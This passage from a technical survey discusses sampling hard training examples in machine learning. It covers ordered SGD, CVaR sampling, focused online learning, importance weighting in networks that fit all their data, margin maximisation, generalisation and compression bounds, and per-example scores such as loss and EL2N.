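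Kawaguchi and Lu also prove a generalisation bound. Let H be a set of models fixed before seeing the data, and M the largest possible difference between two losses. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model h in H satisfies

risk(h) ≤ L_q(h) + 2R_n(H) + (Ms/q) √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) − Q_n.

The Rademacher complexity R_n(H) measures how well the losses of models in H can match random plus and minus signs on n examples. Q_n is the smallest amount by which L_q exceeds the average loss for any model in H, averaged over data sets. It is never negative.

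When one example changes, many losses may move up or down a place in the ranking, but the sorted list changes by at most M in total. No loss has a weight above s/(qn), so L_q changes by at most Ms/(qn). McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to functions that depend only slightly on each input, then gives the third term.

The bound holds even though the choice of examples depended on the data, because it covers every model in H at once. But it contains R_n(H), which can be so large for a big network that the bound is not useful. The third term also grows with s/q. With 60,000 examples, M = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is 0.005 for ordinary SGD and 0.08 when s/q = 16.

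The bound is also a weak argument for ordered SGD. Setting q = s gives the standard bound, which holds for every model in H, including the one that ordered SGD finds. The standard bound replaces L_q with the average loss, which is never larger, and has a smaller third term. Apart from chance variation between data sets, subtracting Q_n cannot offset these increases, because Q_n is the expected value of the smallest gap between L_q and the average loss across models in H.

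The experiments are more persuasive. Kawaguchi and Lu compared ordered and ordinary SGD on 18 combinations of data, model and data augmentation, with ten runs each, reducing q from 64 to 4 as training accuracy rose. Ordered SGD had the lower mean test error in all 18. On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, it reduced the error from 8.08% to 7.04%, or from 6.94% to 6.46% with a learning rate tuned for ordinary SGD. Ordered SGD often had a higher average training loss, as expected from its different objective, so the standard bound does not explain the gain. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD, the improvements were mostly smaller, and the error on CIFAR-10 with augmentation rose slightly. Kawaguchi and Lu say that small groups of examples are informative when they are not outliers or noise, but none of these tests added wrong labels.

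### The worst fraction of the losses

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of the largest αn losses, which makes the focus on hard examples explicit. For the same five losses and α = 0.4, CVaR is (0.9 + 0.2)/2 = 0.55. It equals the ordinary average at α = 1 and becomes the largest loss as α shrinks. CVaR is also the largest weighted average possible when no example may have a weight above 1/(αn). The weights in ordered SGD stay within this limit for α = q/s, so L_q never exceeds the CVaR at that level.

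The classical way to minimise CVaR is to add a threshold τ and minimise

τ + (1/(αn)) Σ max(0, F_i − τ)

over both τ and the model. Only examples with losses above the threshold have a gradient, and each is multiplied by 1/α. With α = 0.01, a uniform batch of 128 contains 1.3 useful examples on average, each multiplied by 100, and 28% of batches contain none. For this objective, it is uniform sampling that needs large weights, and sampling from the tail needs none.

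In *Adaptive Sampling for Stochastic Risk-Averse Learning*, Curi, Jegelka and colleagues (2019) treat training as a game between a model that lowers the loss and a sampler that raises it. The sampler starts with uniform probabilities. After each draw, the model takes an unweighted SGD step, and the sampler multiplies the drawn example's score by a factor that grows exponentially with the example's loss divided by its probability. To keep every probability at or below 1/(αn), the sampler draws one member of a random subset of αn examples. With subsets of size 1, the algorithm minimises the maximal loss.

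For losses between 0 and 1, the CVaR on the training set provably exceeds its minimum by at most the order of √(n ln n/T) after T steps on n examples, plus an error for the model's own optimisation. With 1,000 examples, n ln n is about 6,900, so the guarantee needs far more than 6,900 steps to be useful. New data adds an error of order 1/(α√n), because few examples determine the tail. The proof assumes a learner that nearly solves a weighted training problem in every round. Deep networks are trained with SGD instead, which isn't guaranteed to do this.

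In deep-learning tests, this sampler reached 85% training accuracy in 7 epochs (passes through the data), compared with 9 for average-loss training, while the threshold method never passed 70%. The sampler matched the test accuracy of average-loss training on three image collections and had a lower CVaR. When class sizes were unequal in the training data but equal in the test data, it had the best test accuracy of the methods compared.

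However, a model can have low tail loss and still classify poorly. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of examples with a score of 5 and wrong on 1% with a score of −5. Under the logistic loss, its average loss is 0.06 and its CVaR at α = 0.01 is 5.0. A model that gives both classes a 50% chance on every example has a CVaR of only 0.69. In Curi and colleagues' tests, the threshold method produced predictions close to this, with low CVaR and poor accuracy.

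The idea is also useful outside classification. In *An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization*, Pieraccini and Vanzan (2025) minimise CVaR in problems governed by differential equations. They use a simplified model to find the inputs likely to cause high losses, then sample those more often.

### What each choice costs

Correction is the natural default if the goal is low average loss. However, an example can get an enormous weight when the sampler draws it far too rarely, for instance because its stored loss is out of date. Katharopoulos and Fleuret prevent this by adding a constant, of up to half the average loss, to every example's score. When the constant is half the average loss, no weight can exceed 3.

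Leaving out the weights removes this danger and simplifies the sampler. Training is then steadier when the probabilities are poor estimates, but it can be less steady when they are good. In the earlier example with ten large gradients among 1,000, every weighted gradient had the same small length. Without the weights, half the best sampler's draws have a gradient of length 10, compared with 1% under uniform sampling, so the step size has to be smaller.

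Wrong labels are a stronger argument for correction, because the weights keep the average influence of mislabelled examples the same as under uniform sampling. Suppose 51 of 1,000 examples are mislabelled and have a loss of 5 each, while the rest have a loss of 0.1 each. Sampling in proportion to loss without the weights then makes the influence of the mislabelled examples about 14 times as large.

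A generalisation guarantee is not enough to decide whether to correct for the uneven sampling. London bounds the gap between the risk and the equally weighted empirical risk, even though the SGD update he analyses has no importance weights. Training without the weights can give a small generalisation gap but a high empirical risk, because it minimises a different objective. Dropping the weights therefore makes most sense when rare, correctly labelled cases matter more than their share of the data suggests, and G should then be chosen deliberately.

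### Importance weights fade in networks that fit all the data

So far the model has had to compromise between examples, but large networks often fit every training example. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that weights then gradually lose their effect. They weighted the losses of whole classes to change the objective, which on average is equivalent to drawing one class more often without correction. In their main test, they trained a network on 10,000 photographs of cats and dogs for 1,000 epochs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256.

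Early in training, the share of test images that the network called dogs depended on the weights. By the end there was no clear relation. Networks trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point. However, the first figure compares majority votes of nine networks, which makes agreement more likely. The weights' effect also faded when 5% of the labels were wrong. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, both preserved some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated several of these experiments and reached the same conclusion.

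Once a network separates the classes, fixed weights on the examples matter less and less as training continues. For a correctly classified example with a large score m, the logistic loss is close to e^(−m), so multiplying it by a weight w has the same effect as lowering the score by ln w. That shift is only 5.5 for w = 256, and it stays the same while further training keeps increasing the scores. In linear models, the boundary tends to the one with the largest possible margin, whatever the weights. Sampling in proportion to the loss without correction turns e^(−m) into e^(−2m), which should lead to the same limit.

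Reaching this limit can take much more training than usual. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned the language model BERT, the predictions of heavily weighted models took over 100 epochs to settle, while people usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. The weights would therefore still matter in a normal run. Removing examples from one class also had a lasting effect that weighting did not undo, so a sampler that never draws some examples may change the final model even where moderate reweighting would not.

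Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove that for linear models on separable data, weights within fixed limits change the speed of training but not its limit. After t steps, the distance from the maximum-margin direction is at most of the order of

(ln n + KL(p*‖w) + M)/(γ* ln t),

where γ* is the largest margin, M here limits the size of the weights, and p* describes how much each example contributes to the maximum-margin solution. Only the examples closest to the boundary contribute, so weights w that favour them reduce the KL term. Because progress depends on ln t, halving the numerator reduces the number of steps in the bound from t to √t. This supports emphasising near-boundary examples even when the final model is the same. If no linear boundary separates the data, the weights do change the final solution.

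Adapting the weights during training does not avoid the problem. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that when a model has more parameters than it needs, repeatedly reweighting the examples gives a result close to that of ordinary average-loss training. Adding regularisation does not help if it is too weak to affect training accuracy much.

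*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) attributes the fading effect of weights to the exponential tail of the loss, not to the size of the network. It replaces that tail with one that falls as a power of the score m, such as 1/m. With a 1/m tail, a linear model trained on separable data tends to the direction that minimises the sum of w_i divided by the margin of example i, where w_i is that example's weight. The weights therefore still affect the limit. For two positive examples at (1, 0) and (0, 1), equal weights give equal margins. Raising the second weight to 8 makes the second margin twice the first, but under the logistic loss the margins would eventually become equal again. In tests on neural networks with unbalanced training data, the new loss with weights gave up to 9% higher test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy,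 the multi-class version of the logistic loss.

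## Training for the worst-fitted examples and for the margin

Without importance weights, sampling hard examples more often shifts the objective away from the average training loss and, at the extreme, makes it the largest training loss. Under the zero-one loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a largest loss below 1 means that the classifier gets every training example right, while an average loss below 1 means only that it gets at least one right. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler designed an algorithm called focused online learning to minimise the largest loss, and proved that it can need far fewer steps than uniform sampling.

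### A game between a learner and a sampler

Let ℓ_i be the current model's loss on example i, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The largest loss equals the maximum of Σ p_i ℓ_i over all sampling distributions p, because the sum is largest when all the probability is on the example with the largest loss. Minimising the largest loss is therefore a game in which a learner changes the model to lower the sum and a sampler changes p to raise it.

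The learner can be any algorithm that updates the model after each example and has a mistake bound, a number C that its total loss never exceeds, whatever sequence of training examples it receives. The standard case is the perceptron, which predicts with the sign of w·x and changes w only after a mistake, by adding yx. If the inputs have length at most 1 and some linear classifier separates the data with margin γ, the perceptron makes at most 1/γ² mistakes, or 100 for a margin of 0.1. The bound holds even if a sampler picks examples to cause mistakes, so the proof needs no analysis of how the model and the sampler affect each other.

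Every example starts with a weight of 1. The sampler makes half of its draws uniformly and half in proportion to the weights, so it draws example i with probability p_i = q_i/2 + 1/(2n), where q_i is the example's share of the total weight. The learner trains on the drawn example without an importance weight. The sampler then multiplies that example's weight by exp(ηℓ_i/p_i), with η = 1/(2n). With a tree structure, each draw and update takes time proportional to ln n.

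Dividing by p_i corrects for observing the loss of only the drawn example, and it also lets rarely drawn examples catch up quickly. With n = 1,000, an error multiplies the weight of an example drawn at the uniform rate by 1.65, but multiplies the weight of an example that already gets a quarter of the draws by only 1.002. The uniform draws keep p_i at or above 1/(2n), so no single draw can multiply a weight by more than e. Weights never fall, so an example that the model has learned loses its share of the draws only as the weights of other examples grow.

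### Adding n and C instead of multiplying them

After T steps, the algorithm randomly picks k of the models it has produced along the way. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss of these k models is at most ε on every training example, provided that T is at least 8C/ε and of order n ln(n/δ)/ε, and k is of order ln(n/δ)/ε. For classification, setting ε to 0.49 ensures that fewer than half of the k models err on any training example, so their majority vote classifies every training example correctly. For losses that are convex in the prediction, averaging the models' predictions keeps the loss on every training example at most ε.

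Ignoring logarithmic factors, training for the worst-fitted examples takes about n + C steps, compared with nC for SGD with uniform sampling. Here n is the number of training examples, and C is the most visits the learner may need to a misclassified example. Uniform sampling is slower because a single misclassified example may be left near the end of training, and the sampler draws it only once every n steps on average. For n = 1,000 and C = 100, n + C is 1,100 and nC is 100,000.

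These are rates of growth, and the constants are large. One step of the proof ensures that the sampler's estimates of the losses are accurate, and it requires 6n ln(n/δ)/(ε/8)² draws. That is about 16 million for 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05. (This step also needs 1/ε² where the theorem has 1/ε, which makes no difference when ε stays at 0.49.)

A two-dimensional example from the paper shows the saving. Each input is multiplied by its label, so a classifier w is correct when its inner product with the result is positive. The result is (0.01, 1) in 99% of cases and (0.01, −0.02) in the other 1%. A perceptron starting at zero is almost certainly trained on a common example first, which moves it to w = (0.01, 1). It then misclassifies the rare examples, and each update on one adds only (0.01, −0.02). After 40 such updates, w is (0.41, 0.2), which classifies both kinds correctly. Getting 40 rare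 examples takes about 4,000 draws with uniform sampling, but about 80 if half the draws are rare examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler prove that SGD with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − score), needs on the order of 10,000 steps on this problem. Focused online learning needs on the order of 200, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Total computation again depends on more than the number of steps. With a perceptron on d-dimensional inputs, focused online learning takes about (n + C)d operations, and an earlier method by Clarkson, Hazan and Woodruff takes about (n + d)C. For n = 1,000 and C = 100, focused online learning needs about one ninth as many operations as the earlier method when d = 10, but ten times as many when d = 10,000.

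The saving also depends on the assumption that some model fits every example. Without that assumption, the sampler's errors can dominate. In the game that Curi and colleagues analyse, using a learner with a better guarantee, such as one for strongly convex losses, does not help, because the sampler adds an unavoidable error that grows with √T.

### The face-detection experiment

To test the method, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler downloaded 30,000 photographs tagged "face" and ran an existing face detector on them. This gave 32,000 image patches with faces, and they added 250,000 patches without faces. They then trained a convolutional network with 710,642 weights, using SGD with momentum and batches of 64.

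The theory requires a model that fits every example, so they first trained a network of this kind with ordinary SGD and removed every image it misclassified. This removed about 8,000 images, including one face in eight. They then split the remaining 274,000 into training and test sets in a nine-to-one ratio, so the test set also lacked the most difficult images.

Focused online learning reached zero training error after 30 epochs. Ordinary SGD, starting from the same random weights, still had 0.13% training error after 14,000 epochs. Test error was 0.14% for focused online learning and 0.35% for SGD, or roughly 38 and 96 mistakes on 27,400 images. At a training error of 0.13%, only about one in 12 uniformly sampled batches of 64 images contains a misclassified image. Focused online learning is designed to include about 32 useful images in every batch.

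The learning rate probably explains part of the contrast. In both runs it fell with the step count t as 0.01(1 + 0.0001t)^(−0.75). If t counts batches, as it usually does, the rate had dropped to about a seventh of its initial value by the end of the focused online learning run, and to about 1/630 by the end of the SGD run. Most of the 14,000 SGD epochs therefore used very small steps, and a different schedule might have narrowed the gap. The much lower test error after 30 epochs is better evidence for the sampler than the ratio of epochs.

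The filtering is a more serious limitation. It removed most of any mislabelled images there were, along with correctly labelled ones that were too hard for the first network. The experiment therefore shows only how well the sampler works on clean data, where concentrating on errors is safest.

A second test compared focused online learning with AdaBoost, which used one epoch of SGD as its weak learner. AdaBoost fitted the training set slightly sooner, after the equivalent of 20 epochs compared with 27, but its classifier was a weighted vote of ten networks, which took ten times as long to run. In theory focused online learning should also output a vote, but its last network alone reached zero training error almost as quickly. The theorem does not cover this test because it requires a mistake bound, and the paper gives none for a convolutional network.

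### Sampling by margin through the dual problem

Many boundaries can fit every training example, and one with a large margin is often preferable. Ordinary gradient descent approaches the largest margin only at the logarithmic rate mentioned earlier, because its gradients shrink as the fit improves. Dividing each gradient by the current average loss avoids this slowdown. Ji, Srebro and Telgarsky (2021) derive a sampler from this division in *Fast Margin Maximization via Dual Acceleration*.

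They use the exponential loss e^(−s_i), where s_i = y_i(w·x_i) is the score of example i. The negative gradient of the average loss, divided by that average, is Σ q_i y_i x_i, with

q_i = e^(−s_i) / Σ e^(−s_j).

The q_i are positive and sum to one, so they can serve as sampling probabilities. They are also the variables of a dual problem, which is to find the shortest vector of the form Σ q_i y_i x_i. The length of that vector equals γ̄, the largest margin that any linear classifier can achieve. At the solution, only the examples closest to the maximum-margin boundary have positive q_i.

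The sampled algorithm draws i with probability q_i and adds θ y_i x_i to w, where θ is a step size. For the exponential loss, this is a fully corrected SGD step of size θ/R, because the importance-weighted gradient is exactly −R y_i x_i, where R is the average loss. The objective is therefore still the average exponential loss, although the update looks like an uncorrected perceptron update made whether or not the example was misclassified. If all inputs have the same length, this sampler also gives the importance-weighted gradient the lowest variance.

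Suppose two examples with label +1 lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and w = (3, 1). The scores are 3 and 1, so the weights are e^(−3) = 0.050 and e^(−1) = 0.368, and the examples are drawn with probabilities 12% and 88%. Since w has length 3.16, the margins are 0.95 and 0.32. If θ = 1, drawing the second example moves w to (3, 2), which raises the smaller margin to 0.55 and changes the probabilities to 27% and 73%. Drawing it again moves w to (3, 3), where both margins are 0.71 and both probabilities are one half. No other w gives a larger smallest margin, and 0.71 is also the length of (1/2, 1/2), the shortest weighted average of the two points.

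Doubling w from (3, 1) to (6, 2) leaves the boundary and both margins unchanged, but the probabilities become 2% and 98%. So the preference for near-boundary points depends on the length of w as well as on the margins, and it gets stronger as w grows during training.

For separable data with inputs of length at most 1, Ji and colleagues prove that the margin is at least γ̄ − ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

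t = max{(32 ln n + 64 ln(2/δ))/(γ̄²ε²), 32/(δε²)}

steps, rounded up, with θ = √(ln n/t) throughout. For n = 1,000, γ̄ = 0.1 and ε = δ = 0.05, t is about 18 million.

Each step changes w and therefore all n scores, which must be updated before the next draw. This takes n inner products for a linear model and would take a forward pass over the whole training set for a deep network. The method saves computation only when the alternative requires even more. With a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two examples without writing out their features, a full gradient step takes n² kernel evaluations and a sampled step takes n.

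Ji and colleagues' main method uses full gradients with momentum and approaches γ̄ at a rate of about 1/t² instead of 1/√t. In the example above, its guarantee requires 278 steps and 278 million kernel evaluations, compared with 18 million steps and 18 billion evaluations for the sampled method. With a million examples, the sampled method's guarantee requires about one-fourteenth as many evaluations as the momentum method's. *On Accelerated Perceptrons and Beyond* (2022) includes the momentum method among several accelerated perceptrons that need about √(ln n)/γ steps instead of 1/γ², though each step is slower.

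Combining momentum with sampling worked best in practice, but Ji and colleagues have no proof for it. On the full MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, with fixed features from an untrained network, it slightly beat the batch perceptron, the fastest earlier method for the task. The version with a proof was slower than the batch perceptron.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem here than with the logistic loss. A mislabelled point with a score of −5 gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of a point on the boundary, whereas its logistic gradient is only about twice as large. Wrong labels may also make the data inseparable, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

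### Guarantees that cover every classifier at once

PAC-Bayes bounds include a penalty that grows as the sampler departs from a prior. Some older guarantees have no such penalty because they hold for every classifier in a class at once, as Kawaguchi and Lu's bound for ordered SGD does.

The best known use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. This is the largest number of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way, and for linear classifiers through the origin it equals the number of inputs d. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler quote the following form. Apart from constants and logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier in the class satisfies

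risk ≤ E + √(E·V/n) + V/n,

where E is the training error and V is the VC dimension plus ln(1/δ). For a classifier with no training errors, only V/n remains. With d = 20, n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, that is 2.3% before constants. For the face detector the bound says nothing, since the VC dimension of such a network is typically at least of the order of its 710,642 weights, and there were only about 247,000 training images.

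This bound also supports an argument against minimising the largest loss. A training error of about V/n gives the same guarantee as a training error of zero, up to a constant, so fitting the last few examples seems pointless. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler reply that these guarantees are worst-case upper bounds, which are often far from the actual risk. In their two-dimensional example, any classifier that fits a moderately large training set has zero risk.

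Margin bounds replace the dimension with the margin. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, prove one for linear classifiers and inputs of length at most 1. Write E_γ for the share of training examples with margin at most γ. With probability at least 1 − δ, every weight vector and every γ between 1/√n and 1 satisfy

risk ≤ E_γ + c·[√(E_γ·(ln(e/E_γ)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n)) + ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/δ)/n],

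where c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. An earlier lower bound matches this, so only the constant can improve. Ji and colleagues' sampler fits in directly. Once it has reached a margin above γ̄ − ε, E_γ is zero at γ = γ̄ − ε, and the bound applies without any term for the sampling.

Since γ can depend on the data, giving more attention to near-boundary points does not always improve the bound. Suppose that 2% of 100,000 examples have margins just above 0.01 and the rest have margins above 0.2. With γ = 0.01, the bound is about 0.33c. With γ = 0.2, the near-boundary examples count as errors and the bound is about 0.02 + 0.007c, which is much lower unless c is very small. A sampler that raised the smallest margins but lowered all the others could make this guarantee worse.

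### Models that a few examples determine

Sample compression gives a generalisation guarantee when a small part of the training data is enough to rebuild the trained model, because the remaining examples then work like a test set. *Sample Compression Unleashed* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2024) gives two classical cases. A support vector machine, which finds the maximum-margin boundary, depends only on its support vectors, and a perceptron depends only on the examples that caused an update.

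For the perceptron, the proof is short and allows any sampler. Suppose the final classifier made k updates and gets all the other examples right. Anyone with the ordered list of those k examples can rebuild it, without knowing how the sampler chose them. For one fixed list, a classifier with risk r gets the remaining examples, of which there are at least n − k, all right with probability at most (1 − r)^(n−k). There are n^k possible lists of length k. Adding up the failure probabilities over all lists and all lengths gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

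risk ≤ (k ln n + ln(n/δ))/(n − k).

With 20 updates on 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound is 15%. A margin of 0.1 allows up to 100 updates, and with 100 updates the bound is 78% for 1,000 examples and 1.2% for 100,000. The argument also applies to the majority vote in focused online learning if the list records how many updates each voting classifier had received.

*On the Perceptron's Compression* (2018) uses the same idea to show that a perceptron generalises on data with a margin, and recommends this argument as simpler and more general than the usual analysis of support vector machines. *Stable Sample Compression Schemes* (2020) removes the factor ln n from the risk bound for a perceptron that cycles through the data until it completes a pass without mistakes. The bound is then of order (1/γ² + ln(1/δ))/n, which no method can improve by more than a constant factor when the dimension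 is high.

Most neural networks do not qualify for such a bound, because under the logistic loss every drawn example moves the parameters, even one that the network already classifies correctly. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) points out that using the bound requires a proof that the algorithm produces a compressed model, and that Pick-to-Learn is a notable method that provides this for deep networks.

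Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023) introduced in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, is an extreme form of favouring hard examples. It evaluates an initial model on all the data, moves the example with the highest loss into a training set, retrains on that set, and repeats until the model gets every example outside the set right. The generalisation bound depends only on the number of examples n, the confidence parameter δ and the final size of the training set.

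The selection has a property called preference, meaning that if the algorithm selects a subset T from the data, it would still select T if any examples outside T were removed. This property allows much tighter bounds than those for compression methods in general. Paccagnan and Tirlea (2026), in *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight*, prove that the tightest of these bounds cannot be improved for methods with this property. For 20 selected examples out of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, solving their equation gives a risk of at most 3.6%, compared with about 10% for a general compression bound. A randomised sampler such as focused online learning does not automatically have the property, because removing an unused example can change later draws.

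Bazinet and colleagues used Pick-to-Learn to train convolutional networks to tell pairs of digits apart. For 0 and 8, the method selected 0.87% of the examples. The error bound was 1.04% and the test error was 0.25%, compared with 0.22% for ordinary training on all the data. For 4 and 9, the bound was 2.53% and the test error was 0.77%, compared with 0.44% for ordinary training. On all ten digits, their compression bound on a capped cross-entropy loss was 0.83, while a PAC-Bayes method gave a bound of 0.011.

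Setting aside a test set is a strong alternative to Pick-to-Learn. Paccagnan and colleagues compared the two on 60 sets of 1,000 digits. Pick-to-Learn had a lower test error, 7.2% against 7.9%, because it held back no data. Using a held-out test set gave a slightly better error bound, 12.9% against 14.3%, and took five seconds instead of two minutes. Pick-to-Learn therefore makes most sense when data are scarce and there is plenty of computing time.

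The algorithm is less attractive when some labels are wrong, because it tends to pick mislabelled examples early, and each one enlarges the training set and weakens the bound. Bazinet and colleagues' more general bounds allow it to stop while some errors remain. In their tests on digit pairs, these bounds were lowest about halfway through training, when the test error was still roughly twice its final value.

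### When a few rare examples are enough

None of these bounds shows that fitting the last few examples improves the risk. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue that it does when the data mix typical examples with rare ones, such as images of watermelons in face detection. If 1% of the data are rare, a classifier with an average error of 1% may get every rare example wrong. To have an error of at most ε on each kind, a classifier needs to fit the rare training examples too.

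The obvious way to guarantee this is to collect enough rare examples to learn from them alone. If λ is their share of the data and V now stands for the VC dimension itself, this takes about V ln(1/ε)/(λε) examples in total. The theorem shows that far fewer can be enough, because the typical examples have already ruled out most classifiers. Let H_1 be the set of classifiers with an error of at most ε on typical examples, and V_1 its VC dimension. Let c be the largest number, at least ε, such that no classifier in H_1 has an error on rare examples between ε and c. If n is at least of order

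(V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε + (V_1 ln(1/c) + ln(1/δ))/(cλ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ every classifier that fits the whole training set has an error of at most ε on both kinds.

Suppose that the typical examples rule out everything except rules of the form "has eyes and a nose", built from any subset of four features, and that each feature is the missing one in at least an eighth of the rare examples. Every wrong rule then errs on at least an eighth of the rare examples, so c = 1/8. With V = 100, V_1 = 4 and ε = λ = 0.01, the formula gives about 53,000 examples, of which 530 are rare, while the obvious method needs 4.6 million. Both figures leave out constants and the terms in δ.

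The gap between ε and c is the weak point of this argument. A gap is plausible for a short list of distinct rules, where a wrong rule makes frequent errors. But a small shift of a linear boundary usually changes the error only slightly, so some classifiers will have errors just above ε, and c is then no larger than ε. The theorem still helps in that case if V_1 is much smaller than V. Neither c nor V_1 can be determined from the training data, so the theorem gives a reason why fitting rare examples might help but can't be used to predict when it will.

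### Outliers and the two remedies

One outlier can determine the largest loss, and a sampler that favours errors will keep drawing it. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler accept this objection and adapt two standard remedies. Both assume there are fewer outliers than rare examples. The earlier collection of 1,000 points does not meet this condition, because it has 51 wrong labels and only 20 near-boundary points.

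The first remedy is to train on a small random subsample, in the hope that it contains rare examples but no outliers. If the data contain k outliers and r rare examples, and the subsample has n′ draws with replacement, the probability of failure is at most

0.01 + 0.99kn′/n + exp(−0.1n′r/n).

A subsample fails if it contains an outlier or fewer than half the expected number of rare examples. The paper's setting, n′ = n/(100k) and r at least 1,000 ln(100) k, keeps the probability of failure below 3%. With ten outliers in a million examples, this setting requires training on 1,000 examples and having at least 46,000 rare examples in the full data, and a group that large is not very rare. With 5.1% wrong labels, as in CIFAR-10H, n′ is 0.2, which is less than one example. A random sample of 100 examples would have only a 0.5% chance of containing no wrong labels.

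The second remedy allows the model to ignore up to K examples. Each example gets a slack variable ξ_i, which is 1 if the model ignores it and 0 otherwise, and training minimises the largest value of (1 − ξ_i)ℓ_i. This problem is hard to solve exactly, so the paper suggests letting ξ_i take any value between 0 and 1, limiting the sum of the ξ_i to K, and minimising the largest value of ℓ_i − ξ_i. If ℓ_i is convex in the parameters, so is the new loss. The sampler stays the same, but the learner must also adjust the slack variables. The guarantee therefore requires a mistake bound for this harder task.

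Someone also has to choose K. In the collection with 51 wrong labels, K = 30 leaves at least 21 of them for the sampler to keep drawing, while K = 71 lets the model ignore all 20 near-boundary points too. Even the right K does not determine which examples the model ignores, because the slack goes wherever it most reduces the largest loss, and a rare example can have as high a loss as a mislabelled one. The face-detection experiment tested neither remedy, because the filtering had already removed the images that the first network could not fit.

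## Scoring examples and updating the sampling probabilities

A practical sampler needs a score for each example and a rule that turns scores into probabilities, and both must be fast to compute. Most scores in use increase with the loss, so they have the same weakness as the slack variables.

### Scores from the network's output

Let p be the probability that the current model gives to an example's label. The simplest score is the zero-one error. The score 1 − p also gives weight to examples that the model classifies correctly but with low confidence. London tested both. A third option is the cross-entropy loss, −ln p. All three need only a forward pass, which training computes anyway.

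Two further scores approximate the gradient norm, which minimises variance when importance weights are used. A classifier with K classes usually turns its raw outputs, or logits, m_1, ..., m_K into probabilities s_j = exp(m_j)/Σ exp(m_k). Let y be the vector with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. The derivative of −ln p with respect to m_j is then s_j − y_j. For example, if the probabilities are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the label is the second class, the gradient with respect to the logits is (0.3, −0.4, 0.1).

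By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is

∇F = Σ (s_j − y_j) ∇m_j.

If the vectors ∇m_j are roughly orthogonal and have similar lengths for all classes and examples, the norm of this sum is roughly proportional to ‖s − y‖. In *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021) derive their EL2N score this way and find that the approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs. They average the score over ten separately trained networks and use it to discard data before the final training run.

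Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, arrive at the same quantity through an upper bound. The gradient for the weight matrix of layer l is the outer product of two vectors: the layer's input x^(l−1) and the error signal that backpropagation delivers to the layer. That signal is Δ^(l)(s − y), where the matrix Δ^(l) collects everything between the layer and the logits. The norm of an outer product is the product of the two norms, so

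‖∇_l F‖ ≤ ‖x^(l−1)‖ · ‖Δ^(l)‖ · ‖s − y‖.

The product of the first two factors is at most ρ, its largest value over all layers and examples, so the norm of the full gradient is at most ρ‖s − y‖ times the number of layers. Both constants cancel when scores become probabilities, so the score is ‖s − y‖.

The bound always holds, but it gives good sampling probabilities only if the discarded factors vary little between examples. Katharopoulos and Fleuret expect this because standard initialisation and normalisation methods even out the activations. To check, they computed sampling probabilities for CIFAR-100 images from the last-layer bound and from the loss, and compared both with the ideal probabilities. Over 16,384 points, the sum of squared errors was 0.002 for the bound and 0.017 for the loss. The loss followed the gradient norm only where gradients were very small.

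When p is close to 1, the loss, −ln p, is almost equal to 1 − p, so it falls together with the gradient norm, ‖s − y‖. As p approaches 0, the loss grows without limit, but the gradient norm can never exceed √2. Katharopoulos and Fleuret sampled by loss in their earlier paper, partly because computing true gradient norms made training more than 100 times slower.

### An easy, a near-boundary and a mislabelled example

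In a hypothetical two-class problem, the model gives an easy example's label a probability of 0.99, a near-boundary example's label 0.55, and a probably mislabelled example's label 0.02. With two classes, ‖s − y‖ equals √2(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives the label. The last column below assumes a sampler that draws in proportion to the score from 930 easy examples, 20 near-boundary ones and 50 mislabelled ones.

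| Score | p = 0.99 | p = 0.55 | p = 0.02 | Draws spent on wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one error | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 − p | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 73% |
| Loss, −ln p | 0.010 | 0.60 | 3.91 | 90% |
| ‖s − y‖ (EL2N, last-layer bound) | 0.014 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 73% |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.056 | 0.69 | 0.098 | 7% |

The first four scores rank the probably mislabelled example highest. Its loss is 6.5 times that of the near-boundary example, while its values of 1 − p and ‖s − y‖ are each 2.2 times as large. These two scores remain close with more classes. With ten, ‖s − y‖ is between 1.05 and 1.41 times 1 − p, depending on how the model spreads the remaining probability. The zero-one error is zero for the near-boundary example because the model classifies it correctly.

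Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is and does not use the label. It therefore favours the near-boundary example, but it gives a low score to anything the model gets confidently wrong, including rare examples with correct labels. It also gives high scores to inherently ambiguous inputs, where more training may not help. In this collection, 74% of the draws under entropy sampling would be easy examples, because there are so many of them.

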